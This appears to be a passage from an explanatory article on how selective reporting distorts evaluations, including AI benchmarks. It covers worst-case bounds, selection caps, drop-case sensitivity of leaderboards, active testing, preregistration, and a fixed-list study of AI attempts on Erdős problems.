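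The auditor would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. The 2026 amendments let companies process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect bias, but only if no other party gets access to it. This could make it hard for a company to share the data with an auditor it has hired. The rules for the listed high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

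EU rules for the largest online platforms and search engines give the auditor more control. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the company hires the auditor, but the auditor must choose the size of any sample and the method of drawing it "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must be representative, and the auditor must justify the choice in the audit report. The company must also give the auditor access to all the data the audit needs.

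If the auditor draws records at random from the full list, the usual margin of error applies again. In the lending example, drawing 200 men and 200 women at random could reduce the standard error from 5.4 to 4.9 points. But the company still supplies the list, and a random draw can't pick a record that isn't on it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a draw from a fixed list was random. The auditor has to check separately that the list is complete, for instance by comparing the number of approved loans on it with the lender's accounts.

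## Putting limits on the distortion and removing it

An auditor who has to accept a company's choice of records can still work out how far that choice could have moved the result. The answer depends on what the auditor knows about the records left out.

### When the evaluator knows the size of the pool

Suppose a developer runs a model on 50 tasks and reports 40 of them, of which the model passed 36, or 90%. If the model failed all ten missing tasks, it passed 36 of 50, or 72%. If it passed them all, it passed 46 of 50, or 92%. In general, if the pass rate is p on a reported share r of the pool,

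rp ≤ pass rate on the whole pool ≤ rp + 1 − r

These limits hold whatever the developer's reason for leaving tasks out. The range is always as wide as the share of tasks left out, so reporting 4,000 of 5,000 tasks would give the same 20-point range. An evaluator who requires 70% can accept the model straight away, but one who requires 80% has to ask for more results.

When most of the pool is missing, the limits are too wide to be much use. If the lender in the earlier example supplies 400 of its 10,000 decisions and 60% of those are approvals, the overall approval rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 98.4%. In the neck study, weighting put the checklist's sensitivity at 87%, but without any assumption about the patients who had no scan, it could be anywhere from 21% to 98%. For measurements with no upper limit, such as the time a programmer needs for a task, one extreme missing value could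 move the average by any amount.

The tasks may be a random sample from a larger population, which adds sampling error at both ends of the interval. *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* covers this case for outcomes between 0 and 1. In the example, an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true rate runs from about 62% to 98%. Each end needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because the true rate can't be near both ends at once.

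### When the evaluator can cap the strength of selection

The worst case assumes that every case the developer hid was a failure. An evaluator may have reason to think that the selection was milder. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, showed how to use such a judgement and tried the method on needles collected by a syringe-tracking programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

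The evaluator chooses a cap, γ, and assumes that no case was more than γ times as likely to reach the sample as any other. Each reported case then stands for an unknown number of cases in the pool, but the largest of these weights is at most γ times the smallest. With a cap of 2, the 36 passes and 4 failures give these limits:

1. For the lowest pass rate, each failure counts twice and each pass once, which gives 36/(36 + 8), or 82%.
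2. For the highest, each pass counts twice and each failure once, which gives 72/(72 + 4), or 95%.

For pass rates, the method divides the odds by γ to get the lower limit and multiplies them by γ to get the upper limit. The reported odds are 9 to 1, so a cap of 2 allows odds from 4.5 to 1 up to 18 to 1. The table shows other caps.

| Cap (γ) | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
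| 1 (random sample) | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 93% |
| 2 | 82% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |
| 5 | 64% | 98% |

An evaluator can calculate these limits without knowing the size of the pool, but one who knows that there were 50 tasks can combine the two methods. The four reported failures rule out anything above 92%, so adding a cap of 2 gives a range of 82% to 92%. A cap of 3.5 or more doesn't raise the lower limit, because hiding ten failures and no passes would make a pass exactly 3.5 times as likely to appear as a failure.

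To find the lowest possible average of numerical scores, the evaluator sorts the cases, gives the large weight to the lowest one, then to the lowest two, and so on, and takes the smallest result. Three scores of 40, 60 and 80 average 60. With a cap of 2, the lowest possible average is 55, from counting only the 40 twice, and the highest is 65, from counting only the 80 twice.

The data can't show what the cap should be, so it is often more useful to ask how strong the selection would have to be to change the decision. If the evaluator requires 75%, the table shows that the model qualifies unless the developer was more than three times as likely to report a pass as a failure. The method doesn't cover rules that give some cases no chance of appearing, such as showing only the best of k results.

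According to *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019), the limits are often implausibly wide even for reasonable caps. In an example from *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017), the sample average on a Chilean test was 502, and a cap of 9 allowed a population mean anywhere from 410 to 591. That paper narrows the range by assuming that scores in the population have a symmetric or logconcave distribution. The 2019 paper instead uses outside facts, such as a survey's response rate, census averages, or the direction in which a characteristic affects participation.

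### When the evaluator knows nothing about what is missing

If the developer reports 36 passes and 4 failures without saying how many tasks there were, the pass rate on the whole pool could be almost anything. With 400 tasks it could be as low as 9%, and with 4,000 as low as 0.9%. It could also be close to 100% if the unreported tasks all passed. Reporting more passes doesn't help, because the pool could always be larger.

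Any useful limit therefore needs an outside fact or an assumption, such as the cost of each attempt. If each attempt costs at least $300 and the developer can't have spent more than $30,000, there were at most 100 attempts, so the pass rate is at least 36%.

An evaluator can also calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for luck to explain a result. In the running example, a weak candidate scores above 3 about once in 740 attempts. The chance of at least one such score is 5% with 38 attempts and 50% with 513. Few companies could run 513 clinical trials, but a researcher can easily run a program 513 times with different random seeds.

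### Whether a conclusion rests on a few cases

Besides asking what the missing cases could contain, an evaluator who has the data can ask how few of the included cases would have to be left out to reverse the conclusion. Checking every group of cases is impractical. A dataset of 400 has more than a billion groups of four, so at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years.

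Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a shortcut.

1. Give every case a weight of 1 and calculate how much the result would change if the weight of one case fell slightly.
2. Use these rates of change to estimate the effect of removing each case completely.
3. Sort the cases by estimated effect and remove those that push the result furthest in the chosen direction, until the estimated total is enough to reverse it.
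4. Run the original analysis again without those cases.

Step 4 confirms any reversal the method finds. If the method finds none, the approximation could still have missed a small group.

In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results in the same set of economics papers held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

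A result can have a small standard error and still be sensitive to the removal of a small share of cases. Suppose 40,000 people's incomes rise by an average of $2 after some programme, and the changes have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100. The standard error is 50 cents, so the average is four standard errors above zero. Yet leaving out the 400 people with the largest gains turns it into a loss of about 70 cents. With four million people, the standard error would be only 5 cents, but removing the top 1% would still reverse the result. This sensitivity depends on the size of the effect compared with the spread between individuals, and a larger sample doesn't change either.

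The calculation shows that a small amount of selection in the right place would be enough to change the result. It isn't evidence that the programme failed or that anyone tampered with the data, since removing 400 people at random would hardly move the average. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep such results but to be more careful about applying them to a somewhat different population.

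Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to AI leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model, including Chatbot Arena. The table shows how few votes or games they had to remove to change first place.

| Ranking | Removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, votes by visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
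| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena determined which of two GPT-4 versions ranked higher. In each, a visitor preferred the answer from a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th, to the answer from one of the GPT-4 versions. The Bradley-Terry model treats such upsets as very unlikely, so they lower a score more than losses to equally strong models do.

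Huang and colleagues found that treating closely ranked models as tied doesn't always account for the uncertainty in first place. In some arenas, one model was alone in first place even after they allowed for margins of error, but it lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes. They attribute the stability of MT-bench to its expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between first and second place may be wider.

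### Choosing cases on purpose and correcting for it

Evaluators sometimes select cases to save work. If an expert has to mark every answer, it makes sense to spend more of the expert's time on questions that the model probably gets wrong. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, also called active testing, that does this without distorting the result.

1. A second model predicts how badly the tested model will do on each unmarked case in the pool.
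2. The evaluator gives each case a probability of selection, which is higher where the predicted error is larger but never zero.
3. A random draw with these probabilities picks the next case, and an expert supplies the correct answer.
4. The evaluator weights the error on that case to allow for its probability of selection, and repeats the process.

If the pool has N cases and the expert can mark M of them, the estimated average error is

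(1/M) × (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v_M L_M)

Here L_m is the tested model's error on the m-th case drawn. If that case had probability q_m of being drawn from those still unmarked, its weight is

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

When all the remaining cases are equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. A case that was more likely than average to be drawn gets a smaller weight, and a less likely one gets a larger weight. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), the source of the formula, proves that the estimate is right on average. The evaluator can use the marks so far to decide what to draw next, as long as they record the probabilities.

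Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions, half of which look hard. The model gets 40% of the hard ones and 4% of the easy ones wrong, so its true error rate is 22%. If the evaluator draws hard questions three times as often as easy ones, an unweighted average gives an error rate of about 31%, because three-quarters of the marked questions are hard. Weighting each hard question by about 2/3 and each easy one by about 2 brings the estimate back to 22% on average. Kossen and colleagues saw the same kind of overestimate in their experiments when they left out the weights.

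In this example, 73 weighted questions give about the same precision as 100 random ones. The reduction depends on predicting the errors well. If the evaluator is wrong about which half is hard, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but it takes more than twice as many questions as random sampling to reach the same precision. In the experiments on image-recognition models, active testing typically needed between a half and a quarter as many marked cases as random sampling. One version did worse than random sampling. It relied on the tested model's own uncertainty, which can't reveal mistakes the model makes confidently.

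In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to predict the errors of a larger one. This typically cut the error in the estimate by 25% to 50% for the same number of marked cases. The method did badly on one combination of model and dataset, a failure they traced to wrong answer keys. Their 95% margins of error were slightly too narrow, containing the true value 88% of the time.

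*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds another correction. A cheap model predicts the answer to every case in the pool, and the evaluator uses these predictions to calculate the tested model's average predicted error. For each case an expert marks, the evaluator takes the difference between that case's predicted error and the average, and subtracts it from the measured error. These differences cancel out over the pool, so the estimate stays right on average but varies less. If estimates based on the predicted and true errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance can fall by 64%.

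### Shorter AI benchmarks

The same approach can make it cheaper to run a long benchmark on many models. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict how a new model will do on each question. They ask the new model a selection of the questions, and each one gives an estimate of its score on the whole benchmark:

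average prediction over all N questions + (result − prediction)/(N × q)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability of drawing that question. The final estimate averages these values. If the predictions are 10 points too high on every question, the second term lowers the estimate by 10 points on average, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

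Wu and colleagues tested this on about 2,200 language models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 questions, asking 1,500 chosen questions was as precise as asking about 7,500 random ones, and the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The advantage shrank when they had few earlier results. When a benchmark had no earlier results, they used information from another benchmark, and the chosen questions were at most as precise as 1.32 times as many random ones. They don't expect the method to beat random sampling when there is no predictive information.

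Many other methods pick a fixed short list of questions and predict the full score from it, without this kind of correction. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Drawing questions at random and fitting a regression to predict the rest did better than most of the careful selections. All the methods depended on the new model resembling earlier ones, and they became much less accurate for models stronger than any seen before, which are the models an evaluator is most likely to want a quick answer about.

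The advantage of careful selection disappears as the number of questions grows. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured the smallest difference in accuracy that a short benchmark can reliably detect. With 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, this difference was 2 points whether the questions were chosen at random or by a method called tinyBenchmarks. With ten questions, tinyBenchmarks did better than random selection, but it could not reliably detect differences smaller than 12.5 points.

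### Fixing the cases before anyone sees the results

Random selection would have avoided most of the uncertainty in the first example. If the evaluator had drawn the 40 tasks at random from the 50, a 90% pass rate would have had a margin of error of about 4 points, instead of limits of 72% and 92%. The evaluator should draw the tasks after the developer has finished the model, so that nobody can prepare for them. The evaluator also has to accept the first draw, since repeating it until the result looks right is another form of selection.

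When a random draw isn't possible, the people involved can commit to the cases in advance. One way is to publish a *fingerprint* of the file that contains the test or the plan. This is a short code calculated from the file, and even a small change to the file changes the code. The evaluator can keep the test secret until the models have taken it, then release it so that anyone can confirm it matches the fingerprint. But someone could publish fingerprints of 20 plans and later reveal only the one that gave the result they wanted. A public register that lists every plan under its owner's name makes this harder.

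Researchers can also say which parts of their work they planned in advance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that its authors set their plan for one coding benchmark before checking which answers were correct, but planned another study after seeing outcomes.

Medicine has the longest experience with registers. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two (8%) did. Registration probably explains part of this fall, because it stops researchers from choosing the most favourable outcome after seeing the results. But the later trials also tested different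 treatments, and better standard care may have left less room for improvement.

A register lets outsiders count the missing results, though it doesn't make anyone publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the medical literature with 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals had published 51 of them, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The regulator judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The worst-case formula would have put the share between 65% and 96%, which excludes the regulator's figure of 51%. The range is wrong because the formula assumes that the visible results are correct, and 11 of the published trials presented a negative or doubtful result as positive.

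### Attempts on a list of open mathematical problems

Selective reporting makes it hard to judge how good AI systems are at mathematical research. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". A correct proof is valuable no matter how many attempts it took, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

To measure this, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 conjectures before running any models. The conjectures come from Bloom's website, which collects problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five models made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt counted only if the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved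 none.

The researchers later gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and reported these separately. Counting every attempt, it resolved five conjectures.

| Problem number | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

The model failed on the other 63 problems, including all 172 attempts at the 56 it tried more than once. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. If the researchers had announced only the five solutions, readers could not have told a 3% success rate from a much higher one. The full record also shows that the two original successes weren't luck, since the model solved both problems every time.

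One of the extra solutions could easily have been counted in the main result. The researchers had metered GPT-6 Astra's spending at another model's prices, but its real prices were about twice as high. In the main run, it disproved problem 1, but they excluded the disproof because it actually cost $405, which exceeded the $300 budget. Counting it would have raised the score from two to three.

The 3% success rate applies only to these 68 conjectures, because Bloom picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Other lists give different rates, and the counts can be hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run that resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, but some of the nine were parts or variants of a problem, and only four problems were unambiguously resolved. In another study, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 problems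 listed as open and, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), solved four autonomously. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that the study's other headline ratio, 13 out of 700, is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions the system had found in the literature. No one had independently checked that all 700 problems were still open.

The list of 68 will also become harder to use as models solve more of it. Future models may see the published proofs in training, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. But that would remove every problem GPT-6 Astra solved, so the model would score zero by construction, as it would on a benchmark that kept only the questions it had failed.
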